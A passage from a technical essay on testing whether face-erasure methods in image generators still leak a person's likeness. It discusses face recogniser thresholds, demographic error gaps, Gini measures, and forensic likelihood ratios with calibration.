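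To find out how well such pictures identify people, the researchers collected photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the hidden part of each face. The average similarity between the reconstructions and the senators' official portraits was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini, about halfway between the scores for strangers (0.04) and for two ordinary photographs of the same person (0.71). An imperfect erasure could leave faces with similarity scores in the same range.

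The table shows how many same-person comparisons fell below each threshold. The thresholds are approximate, worked out from the formula above.

| False match rate | ArcFace threshold | Ordinary photographs missed, ArcFace | Unmasked faces missed, ArcFace | Unmasked faces missed, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.0000% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.0000% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
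| 1 in 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.38 | 0.0006% | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 44.5% |

The tiny percentages for ordinary photographs must also come from a fitted curve, since the set contained only 100 same-person pairs. Still, ArcFace clearly matched these pairs easily. A tester who checked the recogniser only on ordinary photographs would conclude that the strictest threshold was safe. But it would find about 92 of 100 leaks like the unmasked faces at the loosest threshold and 48 at the strictest.

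The comparison is limited because Cooper and Farid did not ask viewers whether they recognised the senators. An unmasked face combines a real forehead and eyes with an invented mouth and chin, so some of the faces below the threshold may really look like somebody else. Those would not count as leaks in an erasure test.

The choice of threshold can change the results for a single person even more. The researchers unmasked one senator 100 times with ChatGPT, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 with a mean of 0.42. Nearly all of these images would match at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and about half at 1 in 1,000,000. The scores from Gemini ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. Most of those images would match at 1 in 100, and none at 1 in 100,000. If the Gemini images had come from an altered generator, a tester using the 1 in 100 threshold could have reported that the erasure had almost completely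 failed, while a tester using 1 in 100,000 could have reported that it was perfect.

### Reporting the whole curve

Face recognition testers have long reported results at more than one threshold. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Grother explains that a single percentage is not enough to describe a recogniser's accuracy. The standard report is a curve that plots the false non-match rate against the false match rate, so readers can see both error rates at each possible threshold.

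An erasure test can use the same horizontal axis, plotting the share of the altered generator's images that match the target at each false match rate, from 1 in 100 or looser down to the lowest that the calibration pairs support. The choice of threshold can change which erasure method looks better. Suppose one method leaves a strong likeness in 10% of images, scoring about 0.6, while another leaves a weaker likeness in 40%, scoring about 0.3. At a threshold of 0.2, 10% of the first method's images match the target, compared with 40% of the second's. At 0.4, the first method's rate is still 10%, but the second's falls to zero, so its erasure appears perfect. A person who wants no convincing fakes may prefer the second method, but a single figure at either threshold would not show the trade-off.

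A curve doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, and people who compare dozens of methods need a single number. Testers can report one as long as they choose the threshold in advance and publish the curve beside it. Publishing the individual scores too takes little extra work, and lets others apply a different threshold later or weigh the evidence without one, as forensic examiners do with likelihood ratios.

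The curve should also be compared with others. Images of the target from the original generator show how many matches the recogniser finds when the likeness is certainly present. Real photographs of the replacement, or portraits of comparable invented strangers, show how many it finds when the likeness is absent. In Tok's best condition, the curve for the generated images should coincide with the curve for the replacement's photographs if the redirection worked. If it lay above that curve at the stricter thresholds, some images would resemble the target more than the replacement does, and those are the ones to show to people who know the target's face.

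## How recognition errors differ between groups of people

A threshold that gives a false match rate of 1% over a whole set of photographs seldom gives 1% for each group within it. The rate may be far lower for young men from one country and far higher for elderly women from another. Recognisers also miss true matches more often in some groups than in others. So the same erasure test can give different results for two people even if the generator still produces their likenesses equally often.

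### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A group's error rates depend on where its similarity scores lie relative to the threshold. Suppose the scores between strangers in group A follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the figures that Cooper and Farid measured with ArcFace. A threshold of 0.226 then gives a false match rate of 1%. If strangers in group B score 0.04 higher on average, the same threshold gives group B a rate of 3.4%.

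The ratio between the two groups' error rates grows as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.42, group A's rate is one in a million and group B's is about eleven in a million. Most published comparisons between groups come from security testing at strict thresholds, so their ratios would probably be smaller at the loose thresholds that suit erasure tests.

Missed matches depend on the threshold in the same way. Suppose the leaks in group A have an average score of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.13, roughly like Cooper and Farid's unmasked faces. The 0.226 threshold misses about 8% of them. If the leaks in group B score 0.05 lower, it misses about 15%. The same shift would hardly matter for ordinary photographs of one person, which averaged 0.71. A recogniser can therefore seem fair on ordinary photographs and still miss more leaks from one group than another on the half-changed faces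 that an eraser may leave.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of its tests, calls these gaps differentials. A false positive differential, a gap in false match rates, occurs even with excellent photographs because strangers in some groups get higher similarity scores. One possible cause is too few people from those groups in the training data. A false negative differential, a gap in false non-match rates, depends heavily on image quality. Bad lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose pale skin, and a badly adjusted camera photographs very tall or short people at an angle.

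Grother reports that some recognisers developed in China have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits the explanation that the gaps between groups come from training data. But *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes several experiments in which balanced training data did not remove the gaps. Image quality may also matter for generated faces. If a generator draws some groups with less detail or harsher shadows, a recogniser could miss more leaks in those groups.

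### How large the gaps are

NIST measures false match rates on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It first sets each recogniser's threshold to give an overall rate of 3 in 100,000. Grother's 2026 presentation gives results for an Innovatrics recogniser from March 2023:

- 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35;
- 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under;
- 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

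The last rate is about 220 times the first. Grother picked these groups from a large chart to show the range, so most gaps between groups are smaller. The gaps also differ from one recogniser to another.

Age also affects missed matches. Grother reports that in a test of Clearview AI's 2024 recogniser, searches missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph showed them as young teenagers and the new one was taken ten years later. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60. A young adult who asks for removal should therefore supply recent reference photographs, because a recogniser may otherwise fail to match an image that shows their present face.

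*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tested the UK police's Cognitec search system. Testers searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of the six groups below. A miss is a search that failed to return a volunteer whose photograph was in the collection. A false positive is a search that returned somebody when the volunteer's photograph was not in the collection.

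| Group | Missed at threshold 0.9 | Missed at threshold 0.8 | False positives at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 1.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| White women | 7.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| White men | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the searches missed 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of White volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers. At 0.8 there were almost no misses, but false positives were unequal across the groups. So the threshold determines both how many errors there are and which type is unequal.

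These rates are per search, and each search makes about 180,000 comparisons. If nearly all the false positives for Black women came from the 30,000 or so photographs of other Black women, a rate of 9.9% per search is roughly 3 or 4 per million of those comparisons. An erasure test with a false match rate of 1% uses a far looser threshold, at which this recogniser would probably miss almost nobody in photographs this good. The gap in misses matters for erasure because leaks may be poor likenesses that score close to the threshold.

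With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so closed-set identification worked about equally well for every group, at least with good photographs of people who were in the collection.

The patterns differ between recognisers. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a consensus that women often have higher rates of both errors, but in NPL's test the searches missed slightly fewer women than men. A newer recogniser, from Idemia, has accurate settings with no significant variation between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's tests. Groups can still have different error rates when the variation isn't significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec system gave false positives in 0.6% of searches for Black volunteers and none for White volunteers, and NPL judged the differences at that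 threshold too small to be statistically significant.

### Reducing the gaps to one number

The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences between groups. ISO (2024) published it in October 2024, and ISO already lists it for revision. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, follow it in using the Gini coefficient, a measure best known from studies of income inequality. For *D* groups with error rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and an average error rate *ē*,

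Gini = (*D* / (*D* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ| / (2 × *D*² × *ē*).

The double sum adds up the differences in error rate between groups, counting each pair twice. The result is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. Testers calculate it separately for false matches and false non-matches.

NPL's three miss rates at 0.9 provide an example. The differences between 2.1%, 8.7% and 13.1% are 6.6, 4.4 and 11.0 percentage points, which add up to 22, or 44 when each pair counts twice. The average miss rate is 7.97%, so

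Gini = (3/2) × 44 / (2 × 9 × 7.97) = 0.46.

Because the formula divides by the average, miss rates of 1%, 2% and 3% give the same Gini coefficient (0.33) as rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The second set is ten times worse for someone who wants to know whether an erasure test would recognize their face. The coefficient also doesn't show which group has the most errors.

Error rates can differ widely between groups even when the Gini coefficient is low. Linghu and colleagues trained an ArcFace model on photographs balanced across four ethnic groups and tested it on a difficult set called Racial Faces in the Wild. The model missed about 26% of true matches, and the Gini coefficient for the groups' miss rates was 0.13. The Gini formula implies that the miss rates of the best and worst groups differed by between 10 and 14 percentage points.

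The Gini for false matches was much higher, at 0.64, but it is based on very little data. The values for different models on this set differ by multiples of about 0.06, the step the formula produces when about 11 false matches fall among four equal-sized groups. A deeper ArcFace model had a Gini of 0.88, and a few false matches falling in different groups could account for the whole increase. Reports of a Gini should therefore include the error rates and the number of errors.

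### How the gaps distort an erasure result

Suppose an eraser leaves the likeness of two people, one in group A and one in group B, in 50 out of every 1,000 images. The false match rate is 1% for both, but the recogniser misses 10% of leaks in group A and 30% in group B. The expected number of reported matches is:

- group A: 50 × 0.90 + 950 × 0.01 = 54.5, or about 5.5%;
- group B: 50 × 0.70 + 950 × 0.01 = 44.5, or about 4.5%.

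If the developer requires a match rate below 5%, they will try again to erase the person in group A but tell the person in group B that the erasure worked. The person in group B couldn't tell from the result that their face still appears just as often.

A high false match rate makes the test overcount leaks. Suppose the recogniser misses 10% of leaks in both groups, but the false match rate is 1% in group A and 5% in group B. The test still reports 54.5 matches for group A but now reports 92.5 for group B, more than half of them false. Even if the developer removed every leak, about 5% of group B's images would match.

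To get below a standard of 3%, the developer would have to change faces that were never the target's. When prompted with the target's name, the generator might start producing people of another age or ethnicity, or it might become worse at drawing people who look somewhat like the target. This is over-erasure, and other members of group B are most likely to be harmed by it.

The two errors can also cancel out. If the recogniser misses 30% of the leaks in group B and has a 2% false match rate there, it reports 54 matches, almost the same as for group A. Equal results for two groups therefore don't show that the test works equally well for both.

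For people whom the eraser should leave alone, missed matches instead make the eraser look worse than it is. If the recogniser misses 30% of good portraits in one group, retention in that group can't measure much above 70%, even when the eraser has done no damage. A tester should compare retention with the unaltered generator's result for the same group.

### Human ratings of generated faces

The most direct evidence about generated faces comes from Alper and colleagues, who asked people to compare real photographs of 100 celebrities from the NAMESAKES collection with pictures that SDXL-Base had generated from the celebrities' names. Raters scored the similarity of each pair from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person), and each celebrity received nine ratings. The researchers recruited the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded any who gave a low rating to a hidden pair of real photographs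 of the same person.

The ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with ArcFace's similarity scores, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Agreement was stronger for some groups than for others.

Alper and colleagues describe the 100 celebrities as demographically balanced but don't give the group sizes, so the intervals below assume 25 people in each ethnic group and 50 of each sex. The intervals use Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlations. They would be wider if the groups were smaller.

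| Group | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.05 to 0.71 |
| Asian | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |
| Men | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.79 |
| Women | 0.47 | 0.22 to 0.66 |

The intervals overlap a good deal. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between White and Asian faces about 6% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between men and women about 20% of the time. Combining White and Hispanic faces into one group and Black and Asian faces into another lowers the figure to about 2%, but the only reason to choose that grouping is the results themselves. There is some evidence of a real difference between ethnic groups, but not enough to establish one, and the evidence for a difference between the sexes is weaker still.

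Even if a difference in correlation were certain, a tester could not use it to work out how many leaks the recogniser misses. If ArcFace scored every picture of a woman 0.10 lower than an equally good picture of a man, the correlation within each sex would stay the same, but ArcFace would miss any leaked picture of a woman that the lower score put below the threshold.

A correlation can also fall when the recogniser is no worse, because it depends on how widely the scores vary. Scores vary little in a group if the generator draws nearly everyone in it badly. Suppose scores and ratings have the same relationship in two groups, with the same amount of scatter around it, but the scores are half as spread out in the second. If the correlation were 0.74 in the first group, it would be 0.48 in the second.

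The generator may have memorised fewer Asian people, which could explain part of the low figure for Asian faces. When Alper and colleagues used SDXL-Base's pictures to distinguish real names from altered ones, the AUC was 0.77 for Asian names, the lowest of the four groups. The explanation works less well for Black faces, because the AUC for Black names was 0.96, the highest. However, the altered names may also suggest a different ethnicity from the real ones, which would make them easier to tell apart regardless of memorisation.

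The raters are another possible cause. People tend to be worse at comparing unfamiliar faces from groups they seldom see. Alper and colleagues did not analyse who the raters were, but if most had little experience with Asian faces, their ratings of those faces would be noisier, and the correlation would fall even if ArcFace worked perfectly.

A tester would measure the error rate in each group by taking the pictures in which viewers who know the person recognise that person, and finding the share that score below the threshold. The NAMESAKES ratings are too few to do this well, because they cover only 25 people per group and the generator can't draw some of them. They also cover only pictures from an unaltered generator, so they can't be used to tell how ArcFace handles the distorted faces that erasure can produce.

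### Bias that erasure adds

Erasure can also change how a generator depicts people in general. In December 2025 researchers reported that some erasure methods amplify gender and ethnicity bias in generated images. This could happen, for example, if a developer trains a generator to treat the names of many Black actors as a generic description such as "a man". If the generator usually draws "a man" as White, it will then draw fewer Black men.

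Recognisers rarely confuse people of different sexes or ethnicities, so an eraser that replaces a Black woman with White women will usually get a lower match rate than one that replaces her with other Black women. An ordinary erasure test would score the first eraser higher, but the lower match rate is weak evidence that it removed more of her likeness.

Testing for this kind of bias requires other images. A tester can generate images from prompts that name nobody, such as "a doctor" or "a person at a wedding", using the same seeds before and after erasure, and compare the apparent sex and ethnicity of the people shown. The tester should also make this comparison for the erased names, using altered names as a guide to what the generator would draw if it had never learned the person. Software that guesses sex or ethnicity makes errors, so people should check a sample of its guesses.

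### Which remedies help

The most obvious remedy, a separate threshold for each group, can equalise false match rates but make the rates of missed leaks unequal. In the first example, raising group B's threshold from 0.226 to 0.266 lowers its false match rate from 3.4% to 1%. But if leaks in both groups have an average score of 0.41, the recogniser then misses about 13% of them in group B and 8% in group A. Misses are the more serious error in an erasure test, so Grother's advice to raise the threshold where false positives are a problem would hide leaks here, although it makes sense for police searches.

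Linghu and colleagues object to using a separate threshold for each group when comparing the fairness of recognisers. Many papers choose the best threshold for each group and then report similar accuracy for all of them, which is too optimistic because most real systems use one threshold for everyone. This objection has less force in an erasure test because the tester, unlike the operator of a border gate, knows in advance who the person is and can ask how they identify in order to choose the threshold.

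Calibration for the individual is better. Comparisons with similar people and degraded portraits from the original generator give the tester estimates of both error rates for the person who asked. The tester can then correct the reported match rate to estimate the share of leaks:

*L* = (reported rate − false match rate) / (1 − false non-match rate − false match rate).

For group B in the first erasure example, the corrected share is (0.0445 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.01) = 0.05, which is the true share. The result for group A is the same, so the correction removes the unfair difference. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Degraded portraits may be easier or harder to recognise than real leaks, and a private person may have too few photographs for a stable estimate. If the original generator couldn't draw the person, this method gives no estimate of the misses.

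A second recogniser helps if it makes different mistakes. Linghu and colleagues trained AdaFace and ArcFace on the same balanced photographs, and their Gini coefficients for misses were similar, at 0.12 and 0.13 respectively. Using both may therefore leave much of the gap between groups. A recogniser that works well on the target's group would be a better choice, and NIST publishes ratios between regions, sexes and ages that can help a tester find one. Counting an image as a possible leak when either recogniser matches it will reduce misses but increase false alarms.

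Reviewers who checked only the flagged images would still miss 15 leaks in every 1,000 images for the person in group B, so they also need to check a sample of the unflagged images, especially those just below the threshold. Grother notes that people do worse than recognisers with faces from an unfamiliar group. Reviewers who don't know the target should therefore at least be familiar with faces from the target's group.

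### The objection that the groups are too coarse

Any test of this kind has to put people into groups, and the labels are often crude. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used country of birth in place of race because most of its photograph collections had no information about race, and it limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. NPL analysed three broad ethnic groups. Alper and colleagues had a language model label each celebrity's sex and race from online information. They found 99% of a sample correct, but acknowledge that the labels may not reflect how people identify themselves.

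Broad labels can also hide which people have the worst results. At a threshold of 0.8, NPL measured a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black volunteers overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Kotwal and Marcel cite a 2019 test in which skin reflectance (how much light the skin reflects) predicted differences in performance better than race did.

This is a good reason not to assign someone an error rate based on a label, but groups are still worth comparing. Random labelling mistakes usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If the true miss rates in two groups of equal size are 10% and 30%, and one person in ten is mislabelled, the measured rates will be 12% and 28%. A gap measured with crude labels may therefore be larger in reality, although differences in age or image quality can also produce a gap.

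Group comparisons help identify for which groups a test works poorly. The person who asked for removal needs error rates measured on their own face, which don't require an ethnicity label. The tester can instead use photographs of the few thousand people in a large collection with the highest similarity scores to the target. The false match rate will then be higher than for a random sample of the target's ethnic group, so the tester should report how the comparison people were chosen.

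## From match or no match to strength of evidence

Even when a tester has measured error rates for the right person, a threshold turns every score into a match or a non-match. A score that barely passes counts the same as one near the maximum. Forensic examiners who compare faces for courts have the same problem. Many now report how strongly a comparison supports one explanation over another instead of declaring a match.

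### Two hypotheses instead of a verdict

When a security camera records a robbery, an examiner may compare the robber's face with a photograph of a suspect. The examiner traditionally reports "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* points out that "identification" amounts to a probability of 1 that both pictures show the same person. A comparison of faces can't justify that, because the probability also depends on the rest of the case. For example, if the suspect was in prison on the day of the robbery, the robber must be someone else, however similar the faces look.

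To avoid this, the examiner states two hypotheses and asks how probable the evidence would be under each. The answer is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence, if hypothesis 1 is true) / P(evidence, if hypothesis 2 is true).

Here, hypothesis 1 is that the robber is the suspect. Hypothesis 2 is that the robber is somebody else from the relevant population, the people who could have committed the robbery if the suspect didn't. A ratio of 100 means the evidence is 100 times more probable if the robber is the suspect than if the robber is somebody else from that population. If the ratio is 1, the evidence favours neither hypothesis, and if it is below 1, the evidence favours hypothesis 2.

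To get the odds that the suspect did it, the court has to multiply the ratio by the odds from the other evidence, so a ratio of 100 does not by itself mean odds of 100 to 1. If the other evidence leaves the suspect and 1,000 other people equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1,000 before the comparison, and a ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) report in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* that likelihood ratios have been widely adopted in face comparison. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) strongly recommends them. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, the ENFSI guideline requires a numerical probability and doesn't allow any assessment if the examiner cannot assign a ratio. The UK regulator lets experts assess the strength of evidence in words where appropriate.

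The interpretation part of the international standard ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), applies to both human judgement and statistical models. It requires documented methods that suit their intended use, and says that relevant validation studies should support them. It has sections on both likelihood ratios and categorical opinions, so it still allows the older style of conclusion.

### When the words are stronger than the evidence

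Face examiners often express a likelihood ratio in words, such as "strong support" for the view that two images show the same person. Some scales give a range of ratios for each phrase. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) checked these phrases against results from tests with known answers.

For each pair of pictures, they fitted a bell curve to the examiners' answers, which were on a scale from strongest support for different people to strongest support for the same person. They added up the curves for all the same-person pairs, did the same for the different-person pairs, and divided one total by the other. This gave a likelihood ratio for each point on the scale, and therefore for each pair.

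The calculated ratios were much lower than the examiners' words implied. In one pair from a 2022 ENFSI test, the examiners' answers centred on "very strong support", which the scale equates with ratios of 100 to 10,000, but the calculated ratio was about 10. The highest ratio for any pair in the 2018 and 2022 ENFSI tests was 49.5, and 93% of examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher ratio than that.

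These figures depend on which pairs the tests contained. ENFSI's organisers chose difficult comparisons, so the different-person pairs probably looked more alike than two people picked at random. A ratio of 10 against lookalikes could be much higher against the general public. Aggadi and colleagues accept that their ratios apply only to similar casework. They also pooled many examiners' answers, so the ratios don't measure how well any one examiner performs. But the results show that a phrase on a scale needs checking against known cases before anyone attaches a number to it.

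### From a similarity score to a likelihood ratio

With a recogniser, the evidence is usually the similarity score. The tester collects scores from many pairs of pictures of the same person and many pairs of different people, then fits a curve to each set. A curve's height at a given score, called its density, measures how common scores near that value are. The likelihood ratio is the same-person curve's height at that score divided by the different-person curve's height.

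In this invented example, both curves are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. Same-person scores average 0.60 and different-person scores average 0.10.

| Score | Density, same person | Density, different people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.044 | 0.540 | 0.08 |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.540 | 0.044 | 12 |
| 0.45 | 1.295 | 0.009 | 148 |

For these curves, a threshold of 0.333 gives a 1% false match rate. A score of 0.34 would therefore count as a match, although its likelihood ratio of 0.61 slightly favours different people. Scores near 0.34 are rare for pairs of different people, but even rarer for pairs of the same person. The false match rate describes only pairs of different people, so it can't show which explanation a score supports.

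Because the two curves have the same width, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line:

ln LR = 50 × (score − 0.35).

The slope of 50 is the difference between the two averages (0.50) divided by the variance (0.01). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) derives this formula for the situation described here. Testers more often use logistic regression, which fits a line like this directly to the labelled scores and works better when the scores do not follow neat bell curves.

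The line is steep, which is a reason for caution. An increase of 0.05 in the score makes the ratio 12 times larger, so a small error in the curves can change the conclusion. The highest ratios also depend on the far end of the different-person curve, where a tester has few or no scores.

### Similarity and typicality

A resemblance is weaker evidence if many other people would resemble the suspect just as closely. A likelihood ratio accounts for this when it divides how well the questioned face fits the suspect (similarity) by how common such a face is in the relevant population (typicality). But a similarity score usually depends only on how close the two faces are, so it leaves out much of the information about typicality.

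Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, measured the effect of this loss by simulation. In real casework, nobody knows the true likelihood ratio because the exact distribution of features in the population is unknown. Morrison therefore invented a population of 1,000 sources, which could stand for people, voices or panes of glass, each with a single measurable feature. The sources' averages varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and repeated measurements of one source varied with a standard deviation of about 1. Knowing the whole population, Morrison could calculate the true ratio for any comparison.

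Suppose the suspect's average is 2. Measurements of 1 and 3 are equally close to it, but 3 is rarer in the population. The true ratio is about 3.3 for a measurement of 3 and only 1.5 for a measurement of 1. A method that uses only the difference between the measurement and the suspect's average gives about 1.9 for both.

Morrison drew 100 samples from the population and used each to estimate the ratios in several ways. The table shows the typical error, converted from logarithms into the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low.

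| Basis of the estimate | Conversion to a ratio | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | None needed | 1.12 times |
| Difference only | Bell curves | 1.56 times |
| Similarity only | Smoothed curves | 1.60 times |
| Similarity and typicality | Smoothed curves | 1.22 times |
| Similarity and typicality | Logistic regression | 1.33 times |
| Similarity and typicality | Bell curves of equal width | 1.91 times |
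| Similarity and typicality | Bell curves of different widths | 3.56 times |

Scores that included typicality gave better ratios, but only with a suitable conversion. The last method did worst because the scores did not follow bell curves. Above a certain point, its ratio fell as the score rose.

When Morrison presented the work at a conference, some participants objected that the score itself can be the evidence, which would make the difference-only ratio a correct answer to a narrower question. Morrison replied that a score is only a reduced version of the original measurement, so a fair benchmark should use all the original information. The objectors are right that a ratio based on a score can be accurate on average over many people, but it will be too high for people with common faces and too low for people with unusual ones. That error matters a great deal when the question is about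 a specific person.

Modelling the original measurements avoids the problem but is difficult. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) did this for glass fragments, using the amounts of 18 elements in each. The new method reduced the main error measure by an average factor of 4.5 compared with earlier methods of its type. The best existing system was still 1.5 times better, but it adjusts its output afterward, so the result can no longer be interpreted simply as similarity divided by typicality. A face embedding has 512 numbers, and a tester may have only ten photographs of the target, so scores remain the practical choice.

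A tester can still allow for a common face when building the different-person curve. In the invented example, a score of 0.40 had a ratio of 12. If other people's pictures averaged 0.20 against this target's photographs instead of 0.10, the different-person curve would be as high as the same-person curve at 0.40, and the ratio would be 1.

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) describes three options for disputed texts. An examiner can compare random authors' texts with the suspect's writing, compare them with the disputed text, or use only texts by authors unrelated to the case. This choice, called anchoring, can change the ratio systematically, and there is little evidence about which option is best.

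Anchoring to the suspect only partly solves the problem. In Morrison's population, it would give a ratio of about 2.1 for measurements of both 1 and 3, because the score is still the same whichever side of the suspect a measurement lies on. Likewise, a tester who anchors to the target's photographs will know how often other faces come this close to the target, but not whether the generated face is itself common.

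### Measuring whether the ratios are right

Barlow and colleagues explain calibration with weather forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. For likelihood ratios (LRs), van Leeuwen and Brümmer put the condition as "the LR of the LR is the LR", which means that, among known cases, a ratio of 10 should occur ten times as often in same-person comparisons as in different-person comparisons.

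The average ratio over different-person comparisons should therefore be exactly 1, so no more than one in 100 of them can have a ratio of 100 or higher. If a tester finds five in 100, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the ratios exaggerate the evidence.

The usual overall measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs].

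Each term is a penalty, which is small when the ratio strongly favours the truth and large when it strongly favours the wrong answer. Suppose three same-person pairs have ratios of 100, 10 and 0.5, and three different-person pairs have 0.01, 0.1 and 2:

- the same-person penalties are 0.014, 0.138 and 1.585, with a mean of 0.58;
- the different-person penalties are the same, so their mean is also 0.58;
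- Cllr is therefore 0.58.

Cllr is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for an uninformative system that always gives a ratio of 1. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the same-person pair with a ratio of 0.5 had a ratio of 0.01 instead, its penalty would be 6.66 and Cllr would rise to 1.42, which is worse than the uninformative system's score.

Cllr can be high because the system confuses people, or because it ranks the pairs correctly but gives them the wrong likelihood ratios. Suppose every same-person pair has a ratio of 1,000 and every different-person pair has a ratio of 100. The ranking is perfect, yet Cllr is 3.33, because the ratios for different people all favour the wrong hypothesis. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) explains how to separate the two causes. The tester recalibrates the ratios on the test cases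 themselves, preserving their order, and calculates Cllr again. The new Cllr measures the error in telling people apart (here, zero), and the reduction from the original Cllr measures the calibration error.

van Lierop and colleagues found 136 publications on automated or partly automated likelihood ratio systems, and 80 of them reported Cllr. For face comparison, the values ranged from 0.12 to 1.662. They could not say what counts as a good value, because the choice of pictures may affect Cllr more than the method does.

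### Why the test pictures must resemble the case

*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) compared recognisers with human experts on a 2015 ENFSI test of 17 comparisons between police photographs and security camera footage. The 18 human participants had a Cllr of 0.46, where lower is better. FaceNet's was 0.8, and even ArcFace's best result was close to 1. A newer recogniser, QMagFace, reached 0.13, but this probably overstates its performance because it was the best result from several ways of selecting video frames, all tried on the same small test.

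Many erasure tests use ArcFace, which separates clear photographs very well but provided almost no usable evidence on poor video. Faces that an eraser has damaged may cause the same problem.

Ratios were also more accurate when the researchers calibrated on pictures that shared attributes such as pose and expression with the case, rather than on random pictures. Sharpening the video with CodeFormer, a program that restores faces, made the ratios worse, and the researchers suggest that it may have added false detail. Cleaning up generated faces before scoring them could cause the same problem.

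The invented curves show how a mismatch between the calibration pictures and the questioned picture can reverse a conclusion. A score of 0.30 had a ratio of 0.08, which favours different people by about 12 to 1. But if the questioned picture is badly distorted, and distorted pictures of the same person average 0.40 instead of 0.60, the ratio at 0.30 becomes 4.5 and favours the same person, assuming the different-person curve stays the same. In an erasure test, calibrating on clear photographs would make real leaks in distorted pictures look like evidence that the person has been erased.

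This is why *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) favours methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. This advice is hard to follow exactly. Barlow and colleagues note that there is no clear rule for how similar the data must be, so experts have to choose and then defend their choice with further tests.

### Restating the hypotheses for a generator

A camera picture shows a real person, so it makes sense to ask whether that person is the suspect. A generated face has no such source. Even a perfect likeness of the target is not a picture of anyone who stood in front of a camera. The tester's question is about the generator, so the hypotheses have to be about the generator too:

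- Hypothesis 1: this generator can render the target.
- Hypothesis 2: this generator never learned the target.

The evidence is a set of images generated from stated prompts and their similarity to the target's reference photographs. A photograph or a long description in the prompt can supply a likeness by itself, so "can render" must mean here that the likeness comes from what the generator has learned.

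Hypothesis 1 also has to say how often the likeness appears. A generator that draws the target in every image and one that does so in every tenth image can both render the target, but they predict different evidence. Suppose that under hypothesis 1 a share *L* of the images are leaks, and that the rest look like images from a generator that never learned the target. If *r* is the likelihood ratio for a leak against a chance resemblance, the ratio for one image is

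LR = *L* × *r* + (1 − *L*).

With *L* at 10%, an image with an *r* of 148 has a ratio of 15.7. An image that looks nothing like the target has an *r* near 0, but its ratio is still 0.9, because nine in ten images would look like that anyway. One clear likeness is therefore much stronger evidence than one image that clearly doesn't resemble the target.

#### Controls for "can render"

Portraits of the target from the original generator can serve as control images for hypothesis 1, since they share the prompts and drawing style of the images under test. But they are usually better likenesses than an altered generator's leaks, so using them alone would make a weak leak look like evidence for hypothesis 2.

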